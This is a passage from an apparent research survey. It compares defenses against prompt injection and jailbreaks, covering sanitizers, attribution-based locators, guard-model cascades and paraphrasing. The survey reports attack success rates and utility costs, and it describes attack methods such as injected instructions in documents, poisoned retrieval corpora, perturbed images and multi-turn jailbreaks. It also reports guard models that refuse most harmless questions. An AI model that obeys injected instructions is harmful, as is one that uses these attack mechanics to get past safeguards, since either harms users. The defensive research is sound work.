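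In a text of three sentences, no score can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, so none can reach the 1.5 threshold and this fallback is often used. Clean AlpacaFarm texts averaged only 2.2 sentences. Such short texts may partly explain why changing the threshold made no difference in the tests. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* attributes that result to a clear gap between injected and ordinary sentences.

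### Results on other kinds of documents

PromptArmor and DataFilter did much worse in some later tests than in their own. The table gives the ASR in four of these later tests. The InjecAgent results come from Wang and colleagues, the results on long research papers from Geng and colleagues, and the BIPIA results from the tests of SONAR.

| Test | No defense | PromptArmor | DataFilter | PISanitizer | SONAR |
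|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, plain injections | 34.4% | 11.2% | 2.0% | – | – |
| Questions about long research papers | 92% | 74% | 28% | 0% | – |
| BIPIA, emails | 32.5% | 36.5% | 22.5% | – | 2.0% |
| BIPIA, code | 83.0% | 78.5% | 40.5% | – | 15.0% |

In every row, the method with the lowest rate is the one whose developers ran the test, partly because the tests suit different methods. In the SONAR tests, PromptArmor's guardrail was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues had already found models of that size unreliable. For the research papers, the guardrail was GPT-4o, which had missed almost nothing on AgentDojo, so the length of the documents more likely explains PromptArmor's higher rate there.

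DataFilter was trained on short texts and handles long ones poorly, even without an attack. When a model had to find which of 30 Wikipedia paragraphs matched a summary, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.33 after DataFilter filtered the text. DataFilter also has to write out every word it keeps, which added about six seconds per clean document across the six LongBench tasks.

The tests also differ in what counts as a successful attack. For the research papers, Geng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer began with the attacker's text. In the SONAR tests, an injection counted if it took effect anywhere in the answer. Rescoring another defense, SecAlign, by the SONAR rule gave an ASR of 38% for plain injections, because the model often did the user's task before following the injected instruction. PISanitizer's near-zero rates on LongBench may therefore leave out some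 attacks that took effect later in an answer.

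## What happens when attribution points at the wrong tokens?

A locator is any method that picks out the suspect part of an input, either by attribution or by running a detector on pieces of the text. It can flag harmless tokens and miss part of the attack. The harm from these mistakes depends on what the system does with the flagged tokens.

### How accurate a locator has to be

Suppose a 1,000-token document contains a 30-token injection. A locator flags 60 tokens, and 27 of them belong to the injection. Its recall, the share of injected tokens it flags, is 27/30, or 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged tokens that are injected, is 27/60, or 45%.

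| Response | Effect on the 970 harmless tokens | Injected tokens that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hard removal | 33 deleted | 3 |
| Soft removal | 33 weakened | 3 at full strength, 27 weakened |
| Withholding the document | All 970 lost | None |
| Refusing the request | All 970 lost, along with the rest of the task | None |
| Paraphrasing everything | Any of them may change | Depends on the paraphrase |

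Withholding and refusal need only a yes-or-no judgment about whether an injection is present. Flagging one injected token would lead to the same decision as flagging all 30. But these defenses do more damage than hard removal when the locator flags tokens in a clean document. If it flagged 33 tokens, hard removal would delete about 3% of the text, while withholding would remove all of it.

Hard removal needs exact boundaries, because any error either deletes harmless text or leaves part of the attack in place. Soft removal can work with a rough ranking, as long as the tokens that drive the attack rank near the top. If Token Highlighter weakens harmless tokens by mistake, they still reach the model. Paraphrasing the whole prompt doesn't require finding the attack tokens.

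### Searching for an injection with a detector

A detector built to judge whole documents can help to locate an injection if a program runs it on parts of the text. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, do this in three steps:

1. Split the text into segments, with a boundary wherever the embeddings of two neighboring words differ enough.
2. Find the earliest segment at which the detector flags the text up to that point. Set that segment aside, and repeat until the detector passes what remains.
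3. Check the text after each flagged segment for data that the attacker planted along with the instruction, such as a passage for the model to classify.

The third step is necessary because detectors react to instructions and tend to miss planted data. A small language model tests whether a block of text $D$ fits its surroundings. If $B$ is the user's instruction and the clean text before the block, and $R$ is the text after it, the score is

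$$\log P(R \mid B) - \log P(R \mid B, D)$$

A positive score means the following text becomes less likely when the block is present, which suggests the block does not belong there.

The detector is a version of DataSentinel that Jia and colleagues retrained on short segments. In tests on short texts with seven attacks, the passages PromptLocate found overlapped with the true injections by 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the third step, the overlap for one of these attacks fell from 0.97 to 0.89.

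An injection's exact boundaries matter less when a document has natural units. A shop that summarizes customer reviews can drop a whole review without knowing where the attack begins. But an attacker can spread an injection over several reviews, so Jia and colleagues split one across three reviews and mixed them with seven honest ones. When the retrained detector judged each review separately, it missed 32% of the planted reviews and flagged 44% of the honest ones. PromptLocate's search missed 2% and flagged 1%.

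The parts of an injection that a defense fails to remove are often harmless. In AgentDojo's simulated chat service, PromptLocate found only 73% of the injected words, yet removing them cut attack success from 92% to 5%. The remaining words may still have interfered with the user's tasks. The agent completed 90% of these tasks without an attack, 62% under attack and 71% after PromptLocate removed what it found. In other cases, a few leftover words are enough for the attack to work, as in the suffix-filter tests, where two of them jailbroke GPT-3.5.

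The effect of losing harmless tokens depends on the task. If the 33 deleted tokens came from the menu in the caterer's email, the user would hardly notice, but if they included the Wednesday deadline, the to-do list would be wrong. In tests by Jia and colleagues, summaries recovered fully after PromptLocate cleaned the text. Spam detection accuracy, which fell from 89% to 45% under attack, recovered only to 76%. Lost text may explain the difference, since a few words can decide whether a message is spam while a summary draws on the whole text, but the results do not separate its effect from that of leftover injection.

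### Gradients, attention and leaving text out

Attribution methods differ in how they measure influence. Gradient methods, such as Token Highlighter's score, estimate how much a tiny change to a token's embedding would affect the output. Attention methods add up the attention that the output tokens pay to each part of the input. Leave-one-out removes a piece of text and measures how much less likely the output becomes. If $x$ is the full input and $y$ the output, the score of piece $i$ is

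$$v_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x \text{ without piece } i)$$

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, compared these methods using Llama-3.1-8B and questions about documents of about 11,000 words. They planted the same malicious instruction five times in each document, and each method had to pick out the five 100-word pieces that had most influenced the answer. Some instructions ran across two pieces, so there were often more than five pieces to find and recall could not reach 100%.

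| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6% | 4% | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Shapley values | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| Scoring each piece alone | 94% | 77% | 4.2 |
| Average attention | 77% | 63% | 2.1 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 21.7 |

Leave-one-out did badly because the instruction was repeated. Removing one copy changes little when four others produce the same output, so every copy gets a low score. Shapley values reduce this problem by averaging a piece's effect over many combinations of the other pieces, but this takes much longer. Scoring each piece alone was fast, and it was accurate because each copy worked by itself, but it can miss an attack whose parts only work together.

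Repeated instructions also dilute attention. The weights in each attention head add up to 1, so if $m$ tokens attract attention equally, none can receive more than $1/m$. AttnTrace therefore takes 30 random samples of the document, each with 40% of the pieces. On average, a sample contains only two of the five copies, so fewer copies compete for attention. In each sample that contains a given piece, AttnTrace averages the attention on the piece's five most-attended tokens. If $a_b(i)$ is this average for piece $i$ in sample $b$, the final score is

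$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{b \,:\, i \in S_b} a_b(i)$$

where $S_b$ is the set of pieces in sample $b$. AttnTrace ignores the other tokens because attention tends to collect on a few, such as periods, and the rest mostly add noise.

The poor result for gradients contrasts with the finding in Token Highlighter, where weakening the tokens with the highest gradient scores worked much better on Vicuna than weakening random ones. Wang, Geng and colleagues suggest that gradients become especially noisy in long inputs. A ranking that finds a suffix in a short prompt may therefore be useless for a long document.

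Length also affects PromptLocate. When Wang, Geng and colleagues ran it on the same kind of long documents, it flagged an average of 1,173 tokens, 1,093 of them harmless. That is a precision of 7%, so hard removal would delete far more harmless text than in the worked example. They suspect that PromptLocate's detector needs training on long texts.

On short texts, PromptLocate did better than attribution. Jia and colleagues tested leave-one-out, Shapley values and scoring each piece alone, and the results overlapped with the true injections by only 0.21 to 0.78. One reason is that an injection can spoil the user's task even when the model doesn't follow it. Attribution then identifies the causes of a confused answer, which may not lead to the injected text. The comparison may be unfair to some of these methods, because Jia and colleagues report choosing the score thresholds with the lowest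 similarity to the true injection on practice data, though this may be a slip in wording.

### Testing whether scores are faithful

An attribution is faithful if its scores reflect what the model actually uses. Researchers usually test this by changing the tokens with high scores and measuring the effect on the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines one such measure, comprehensiveness, as

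$$\mathrm{COMP} = s(x) - s(x \setminus R)$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for its original output and $x \setminus R$ is the input without the highlighted tokens $R$. If deleting them lowers the output's probability from 0.9 to 0.2, comprehensiveness is 0.7. A companion measure, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the various tests of faithfulness are not equivalent, so a method can pass one and fail another.

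*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the test also has to measure the same output that the scores describe. In its next-token prediction experiment, attribution rankings beat random rankings for 91% of predictions when the test deleted tokens and 78% when it inserted them.

Deleting tokens can produce broken text unlike the model's training data, and that alone may change the output. One alternative is to blank out token embeddings at random, with probabilities based on their scores. But Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in this test. When it measures sufficiency, a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words, which can make it look better. They correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen to give every method the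 same average. For example, taking the square roots of 0.64 and 0.16 raises their average from 0.4 to 0.6.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and requires that the model's training cover the kinds of change the test makes. By that standard, faithfulness tests on ordinary models are questionable, since few such models are trained on text with random gaps or on shrunken embeddings. Hard and soft removal make the same unusual changes, so a defense can alter a model's answer even when it removes nothing important.

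A faithful attribution score can still mislead a defender because it identifies whatever caused an output, malicious or not. This is why Geng and colleagues use a helper model that follows instructions in the document instead of answering the user's question.

### When the attacker's answer starts with an ordinary word

Computing gradients for a complete answer is slow, so a defender may use only the first token. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shortcut fails when the attacker's answer begins with a word that the model would have used anyway.

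Zhang, Ma and colleagues studied attacks in which someone alters an image, often so slightly that people barely notice, to make a model that reads both images and text give an answer the attacker has chosen. The model converts the image into a sequence of embeddings called image tokens. When the researchers blanked out short runs of these tokens, most runs made little difference, but blanking certain narrow stretches greatly weakened the attack. A defense could therefore blank out just those tokens if it could find them.

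Suppose a user asks what is on a plate in a photo, and the model would normally answer "The plate holds pasta." An attacker wants the answer "The recipe is on this website," followed by a link. Both answers start with "The", and if the model is already almost certain to start with that word, no image token can make it much more likely. Let $\pi_v$ be the probability of each possible first word $v$, and $z_v$ the raw score from which the model computes it. For the expected first word $\tau$, the gradient with respect to image token $e_j$ is

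$$\nabla_{e_j} \log \pi_\tau = \nabla_{e_j} z_\tau - \sum_v \pi_v \nabla_{e_j} z_v$$

As $\pi_\tau$ approaches 1, the sum approaches $\nabla_{e_j} z_\tau$ and the gradient approaches zero. The remaining gradient has little to do with the website, which the answer mentions only later.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues instead use the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_1$, the list of numbers from which the model predicts the first word. This list may already contain information about the rest of the answer. The score of image token $j$ is

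$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert \mathbf{h}_1 \rVert_2 \big\rVert_2$$

The defense, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), scores each image token by how strongly it affects the length of the vector $\mathbf{h}_1$, then sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero.

They also prove that this score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient for the full answer, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that the later words depend on the image mainly through $\mathbf{h}_1$, although the model can also attend directly to the image tokens when it generates those words.

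In a controlled test, both scores reduced the attack success rate to 0.9% when the two answers began with different words. When the answers began with the same word, 31% of attacks still succeeded with the first-word gradient and 25% with the hidden-state score. These percentages are consistent with a test of 110 cases, in which case the gap between 31% and 25% would be only seven attacks.

The hidden-state score also did better than the first-word gradient against two published jailbreaks that steer the beginning of the answer, though it did not stop them completely. For UltraBreak, the success rate was 72% without a defense, 13% with the first-word gradient and 8% with the hidden-state score. For JPS, the rates were 98%, 32% and 20%.

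GTM can also remove image tokens that a harmless question needs. The main text of *Localize and Neutralize* reports almost no loss of usefulness, but an appendix shows that the score on MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding, fell from 62.3 to 56.8. Accuracy on questions about very small objects fell about as much, from 67.6% to 61.8%.

The defense DiffPure regenerates the whole image, so it works more like paraphrasing and needs no locator. In one set of tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, it stopped every attack but garbled text in the images. When a user asked for the total price of two bottles of wine, the model answered $233.98 with DiffPure and the correct $249.98 with GTM.

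### Using influence scores to flag documents

Influence scores can also help a system decide whether to flag text. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Token Highlighter's score for systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. The method, TRACE, looks for attacks in which someone plants several documents that support the same false answer. These documents don't need to contain instructions, so a sanitizer that looks for instructions could miss them.

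For each question, the system retrieves five documents, and TRACE checks them before the model answers:

1. In each document, it finds the five tokens that most influence the probability of the sentence "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question.
2. It keeps any word or phrase that appears among these tokens in at least four documents.
3. It repeats the scoring with each of these phrases as the target sentence, and flags the set if the same influential token appears in at least three documents.

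With these settings, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned sets and 13% of clean ones, averaged over three models. It also identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81% of the poisoned sets.

TRACE can easily mistake influential text for malicious text. When Chen, Chen and colleagues had TRACE stop ignoring punctuation, it flagged 73% of clean sets. On 17 clean sets in which at least three documents supported the correct answer, it raised a flag 39% of the time. Five genuine documents that name the same capital city can look much like five planted ones. A system that deleted the phrases TRACE finds could therefore delete the correct answer.

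Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE for initial screening, with a further check before the system blocks anything. TRACE can also miss a single false document because it relies on repetition.

### Running attribution first and keeping the original

Attribution scores belong to positions in a particular sequence of tokens. If a system paraphrases a document, the 57th token may become a different word, and the original scores no longer match the text. Scoring the paraphrase instead would show what drives the model's response to the new wording, not where the attack was in the original. A system that uses both methods should therefore run attribution before paraphrasing.

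Deletion and retokenization also shift token positions. If a sanitizer deletes 60 tokens near the start of a document, the 500th token becomes the 440th. Recording each flagged passage by its character positions in the original document avoids this problem. It also helps when the model that scores the text and the model that answers the user have different tokenizers.

Some methods, such as AttnTrace, can only run after the model has produced an output. A system that uses AttnTrace for cleaning therefore has to generate an answer, find the text that caused it, clean that text and generate a new answer. If the model is an agent, the system also has to hold back any payment or email until the check is complete.

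Attribution can make refusal more accurate by giving the detector less to read. In a test by Wang, Geng and colleagues, DataSentinel flagged every clean long document. When they gave it only the three pieces AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of clean documents, but it now missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type. A system that withholds a document can also show the user the passage that triggered the decision, so the user can spot a mistake and restore the document.

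Investigators can use the same methods after an attack, a practice that *TracLLM* (2025) calls context traceback. In one example from Wang, Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote a very positive review of a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace ranked the passage with the instruction first out of all the passages in the 18,350-word paper. It analyzed the text with Llama-3.1-8B because outsiders cannot read GPT-4o-mini's attention weights.

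This kind of investigation requires the original text and the model's output, so the system should log both, along with the deleted passages. If a sanitizer silently cleans a document and stores only the cleaned version, the evidence of the attack and of the sanitizer's own mistakes is lost. If the Wednesday deadline is then missing from a summary, nobody can tell from the log whether the caterer left it out or the sanitizer deleted it.

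## Against jailbreaks, which strategy blocks more and costs users less?

In recent tests, combinations of guard models stopped most jailbreaks and harmed ordinary use fairly little. Rewriting stopped some attacks that a guard model missed, but it often damaged harmless questions more. Few experiments test both strategies on the same attacks and also measure that damage, so the comparison has to draw on several studies.

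### Testing defenses with equal query budgets

In CASCADE, Luo and Han compared 19 attacks and 15 defenses. They sorted the attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of attempts per harmful goal. Attacks with suffixes optimized on other models got 15 attempts. Templates that dictate the answer's style and templates that give the model a persona got 5 each. Templates that disguise the request, for example as a piece of code, got 36, and attacks written by a second language model got 80. A goal counted as met if any attempt succeeded.

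Even with no jailbreak, Vicuna complied at least once with 58% of 100 plain harmful requests when each was tried 5 times, and with 98% when each was tried 80 times. Success rates depend on the number of attempts, so rates from different groups are not directly comparable. Newer models were harder to attack. The AIM role-play template never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, probably because developers have trained newer models to refuse well-known personas. Plain requests succeeded 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.

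Luo and Han then chose five attacks for testing the defenses. Adaptive and DSN both use optimized suffixes. Refusal suppression forbids the phrases that a model normally uses to decline. SequentialBreak hides the harmful request in a series of harmless ones, and ReNeLLM has a language model reword the request and nest it inside an ordinary task. If $A$ is this set of attacks, and $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ and $\mathrm{ASR}'_a$ are the success rates of attack $a$ without and with a defense, the defense's score is

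$$\text{average reduction} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_a-\mathrm{ASR}'_a}{\mathrm{ASR}_a}$$

A drop from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% reduction. Luo and Han measured this reduction on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They measured utility as the relative change in AlpacaEval win rate on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

| Stage | Defense | Reduction in ASR | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
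| Input guard | Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Input guard | Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Input guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Input guard | WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Input guard | Prompt Guard 2 + gpt-oss-safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Input guard | Prompt Guard 2 + WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Input guard | All four | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Input modification | Optimized safety suffix (RPO) | 2.2% | −16.3% |
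| Input modification | Sample refusals | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Input modification | Self Reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Input modification | Sample refusals + Self Reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Output guard | Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| Output guard | WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Output guard | Llama Guard 3 + WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Output guard | Four guard models | 87.6% | −9.1% |
| Two stages | Prompt Guard 2 + gpt-oss-safeguard, then Llama Guard 3 + WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% |
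| Three stages | The same input guards, Self Reminder, then three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% |

Results differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Prompt Guard 2 stopped every Adaptive and refusal-suppression attack but did nothing against ReNeLLM, which still succeeded on more than 90% of goals.

Input and output guards work well together because they miss different attacks. On Vicuna, Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard cut SequentialBreak's success rate from 100% to 19% but left ReNeLLM's at 48%. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which also check the answers, cut ReNeLLM's to 11% but left SequentialBreak's at 56%. With all four guards, ReNeLLM succeeded on 4% of goals and SequentialBreak on 20%. Adding the output guards lowered utility by less than one further point, perhaps because the guards tend to block the same harmless prompts.

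Small differences between these figures may be noise. For example, 3% of Adaptive attacks got past the four guards, even though the two input guards alone had stopped all of them.

In tests with 200 harmful goals from a different collection, the three-stage system also reduced attack success on two newer models, by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with almost no loss of utility. But its guards have 43 billion parameters in total, and it added about two seconds to each answer in a test with Llama-3.1-8B. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together have 7 billion parameters and added no measurable delay. Luo and Han left out the strongest commercial models because attacks almost never succeeded against them in pilot runs.

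### Adding a safety prompt is different from rewriting

CASCADE's poor results for "input modification" come entirely from defenses that add text to the prompt, such as Self Reminder, a set of sample refusals or a suffix optimized to encourage refusal. These defenses leave the harmful request and the jailbreak unchanged, so the results don't show how well sanitizing works.

In CASCADE, Luo and Han started with six input-modification methods, of which only SmoothLLM changes the user's words. They measured utility first and then tested only the best four methods against attacks. SmoothLLM was not among those four, so CASCADE has no results on how well rewriting stops jailbreaks. However, SmoothLLM, with 10% of characters altered, must have lost at least 16.3% of utility, because the fourth-placed method lost that much.

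Adding safety prompts to guard models helped little. Putting Self Reminder in front of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard left the reduction in attack success at 83.7% and increased the loss of utility from 7.4% to 9.2%. In the three-stage system, it raised the reduction in attack success from 95.9% to 97.4% and increased the loss of utility by one point.

### Why rewriting fails on fluent prompts

Pratap and colleagues tested several rewriting methods in an audit of six defenses. They used six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and GitHub. The prompts were in fluent English and relied on role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defense and predicted what would happen if fluent prompts violated it.

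The audit produced 13,800 records, 6,000 of them from conversations in which the attacker spread a request over four messages. The table gives the attack success rate for single prompts. Self-Denoised Smoothing makes seven copies of the prompt, hides 30% of the tokens in each, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over the copies.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic Smoothing | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Erase-and-check | Perplexity filter |
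|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% | 20% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% |

SmoothLLM's edits work by breaking a fragile suffix. Role-play attacks have no such suffix, so the edits rarely stop them. On Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the success rate of these attacks from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typos disturb the wording the model has learned to refuse but leave the story intact. Jain and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why retokenization made Vicuna slightly worse at refusing.

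Semantic Smoothing relies on rewrites that preserve a prompt's meaning but disrupt an attack. A fluent jailbreak works through its meaning, so a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the attack. Self-Denoised Smoothing has much the same problem, because the most natural way to fill gaps in a role-play prompt is to restore the role-play. Self-Denoised Smoothing halved attack success on Granite but raised it on Phi-4.

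The average attack success rate against erase-and-check was 13.2% whether the defense deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens, because no deletion left a plain harmful request for the filter to catch. But the audit's version may differ from the original defense. In 283 records, the filter judged every shortened prompt unsafe. The defense should have refused all of these, but 91 ended in a successful jailbreak.

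The perplexity filter detected none of these prompts, because they were at least as predictable as ordinary text. The 3,000 records behind that result are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be, because they come from the same 100 prompts, each scored at five thresholds for six models.

Some of the differences in the table are probably noise. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter either refuse a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither should make a model comply more often. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check, and to 5% on Gemma with the perplexity filter. SmoothLLM's 14-point increase on Phi-4 is statistically significant by itself (p ≈ 0.03), but it is one of 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for that.

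Other experiments make it more plausible that SmoothLLM can make models less safe. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), SmoothLLM raised the success rate of a different jailbreak on Llama-3-8B from 86% to 95%. Mia and colleagues sent models 200 plain harmful requests and found that SmoothLLM raised compliance from 2.5% to 8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.7% to 11.5% on Qwen3.5-4B.

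Refusing didn't do well in the audit's longer conversations either. A monitor checked each conversation after every message and could stop it. It raised an alarm in only 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and in 15% of those that did not. Each message looked harmless, so the suspicion the monitor was supposed to accumulate never built up. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single prompts without a defense, but it was jailbroken in 76% of these conversations. Pratap and colleagues did not run the conversations without the monitor, so its net effect is unknown.

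The attackers in this audit did not know which defense they faced and did not adapt their prompts to it, so the defenses failed against attacks that anyone could copy from the internet. The audit did not test a guard model like WildGuard, which is trained to recognize harmful requests however they are worded, so it is not evidence against refusal in general.

### Does the defense or the model deserve the credit?

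Four of the six models in the audit refused every prompt without any defense, so even a useless defense placed in front of them could have appeared to stop every attack. Wang, Ji and colleagues therefore report a "pass guardrail rate" alongside the attack success rate (ASR). This is the share of attacks that get past the guard, whether or not the model then refuses them.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, divided the refusals themselves between guard and model. When a guard blocks a prompt, the software returns a fixed message and never calls the model, so a program can count blocks by looking for that message. A judge model identifies refusals among the remaining answers. The guard's share is then

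$$\text{guard's share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

In one set of tests, WildGuard screened requests before they reached InternVL3-8B or Pixtral-12B, two models that read both text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests, disguised either as code to complete or as formal logic. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of them, and the models refused another 34 to 44. WildGuard therefore accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals, though a developer might credit it with all of them.

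WildGuard's share depended on the text it received. When the attacker put the request in an image, which WildGuard cannot read, WildGuard blocked nothing and its share was 0%. In a third setting, the researchers gave WildGuard the plain request behind the disguise, and it blocked 98 of 100, for a share of 99%. No real guard would have that text, but a testing program can supply it by mistake if its records do not separate the original request from the attacker's prompt.

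If a model refuses most harmful requests by itself, its developer may not notice that a guard is ineffective until they switch models. Zhang, Guan and colleagues put plainly written harmful requests in images. Qwen3-VL-8B refused most of them by itself, and the attack success rate with WildGuard was only 4%. Pixtral answered most of them, and its attack success rate was about 60% with or without a text-only guard. With a guard that could read images, the rate was only 2%.

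A guard's refusal rate also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. Some of the prompts that WildGuard blocked would have failed anyway, so 28 to 30 blocks lowered attack success by only 9 to 20 percentage points. The same experiment tested Semantic Smoothing, which rewrites prompts, so it compares refusing and rewriting directly.

| Attack and model | No defense | WildGuard (refuses) | Semantic Smoothing (rewrites) |
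|---|---|---|---|
| Code, InternVL3 | 57% | 48% | 2% |
| Code, Pixtral | 60% | 44% | 2% |
| Formal logic, InternVL3 | 39% | 25% | 30% |
| Formal logic, Pixtral | 51% | 31% | 47% |

Rewriting nearly eliminated the attack disguised as code, probably because a paraphrase destroys the template that hides the request. WildGuard often missed this attack. Rewriting can thus outperform a guard when a jailbreak depends on its format, even if that format isn't gibberish. However, WildGuard did better than rewriting against the attack that used formal logic.

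### Refusing harmless questions that look harmful

A defense can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing nearly every request. In one of Zhang, Guan and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the lowest attack success rate refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

Mia and colleagues measured how the defenses affect answers to harmless questions with XSTest, a set of 250 such questions that resemble harmful ones. They counted both partial and full refusals. They also ran nine jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 harmful requests for each. The quality score in the table averages the relevance, quality and helpfulness of the model's answers to the harmless questions.

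| Defense | Jailbreak ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest refusals, Qwen3.5-4B | Quality score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% | 76.0% |
| Paraphrase | 0.7% | 33.2% | 18.8% | 47.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 66.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 21.1% | 46.8% | 2.8% | 56.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Self Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 4.8% | 75.3% |

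Paraphrasing stopped nearly every jailbreak, including fluent ones. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 76% to zero and PAIR's from 22% to 2%. This seems to conflict with the audit, where rewriting fluent prompts did not help, possibly because the paraphrases here were poor. With paraphrasing, Llama refused a third of the harmless questions, and the helpfulness of its answers fell by half. Paraphrases that leave out much of an ordinary question may also leave out much of a jailbreak. Paraphrasing also raised Llama's compliance with plain harmful requests from 2.5% to 6.5%.

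Rewriting also made users wait longer. The average response time on Llama rose from 14 seconds to 41 with paraphrasing and to 59 with SmoothLLM. On Qwen, SmoothLLM raised it from 72 seconds to 825.

Guard models can over-refuse too, as rewriting does, but their rates vary widely. Prompt Guard refused every harmless question in the tests by Mia and colleagues. In CASCADE, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together refused only 1.2% of the same set of questions, so Prompt Guard's 100% refusal rate probably reflects an older version or a badly chosen threshold.

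Zhang, Guan and colleagues found a similar contrast between two other guards. WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly written harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. But their figures imply that WildGuard also blocked 78 of 100 harmless OR-Bench questions chosen because they look dangerous, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 10. On more ordinary OR-Bench questions, WildGuard blocked 13 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 1.

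The choice of benchmark can reverse how two defenses rank. In CASCADE's tests on the two newer models, the three-stage system refused about 8% of XSTest questions, compared with 1.2% for the pair of Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard. But on AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, the three-stage system hardly changed utility, while the pair lowered it by 6% and 10%. XSTest therefore matters more for a developer who expects many questions about medicine or security, and AlpacaEval for one who runs a general assistant.

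On current evidence, combined guards offer the better trade-off. The three-stage system removed at least 96% of successful attacks and refused about 8% of the look-alike questions. Paraphrasing removed 98% on Llama-3.1-8B but raised its refusal rate by 25 percentage points. The gap between these results is only approximate because they come from different models and attacks, and because CASCADE allowed many attempts per goal.

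Added safety prompts also tend to cause more refusals of harmless questions than a well-tuned detector, though not on every model. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) compares the two defenses on diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of an answer in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Its detector, ReFuse, reads the model's internal numbers for the prompt and the still-blank answer, and refuses before the model writes anything. On LLaDA-8B, the average attack success rate was 63% without a defense, 28% with the safety prompt Self Reminder and 3% with ReFuse. The model refused 12% of harmless XSTest questions without a defense, 21% with Self Reminder and 16% with ReFuse. On Dream-7B, attack success was almost the same with the two defenses, about 14% and 13%, but ReFuse refused more of the harmless questions, 33% compared with 27%.

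## Against injected instructions, which strategy better protects the user's task?

In direct comparisons, agents finish far more of their users' tasks when a sanitizer removes injected instructions from documents than when a detector flags the documents. But the main comparison is between a weak detector and a strong sanitizer, and sanitizing also has drawbacks when there is no attack.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

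Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, which has four simulated environments. Debenedetti and colleagues left placeholders in its emails, files and web pages where a test can insert an injection. Within each environment, they paired every user task with every attacker goal. The banking environment, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases.

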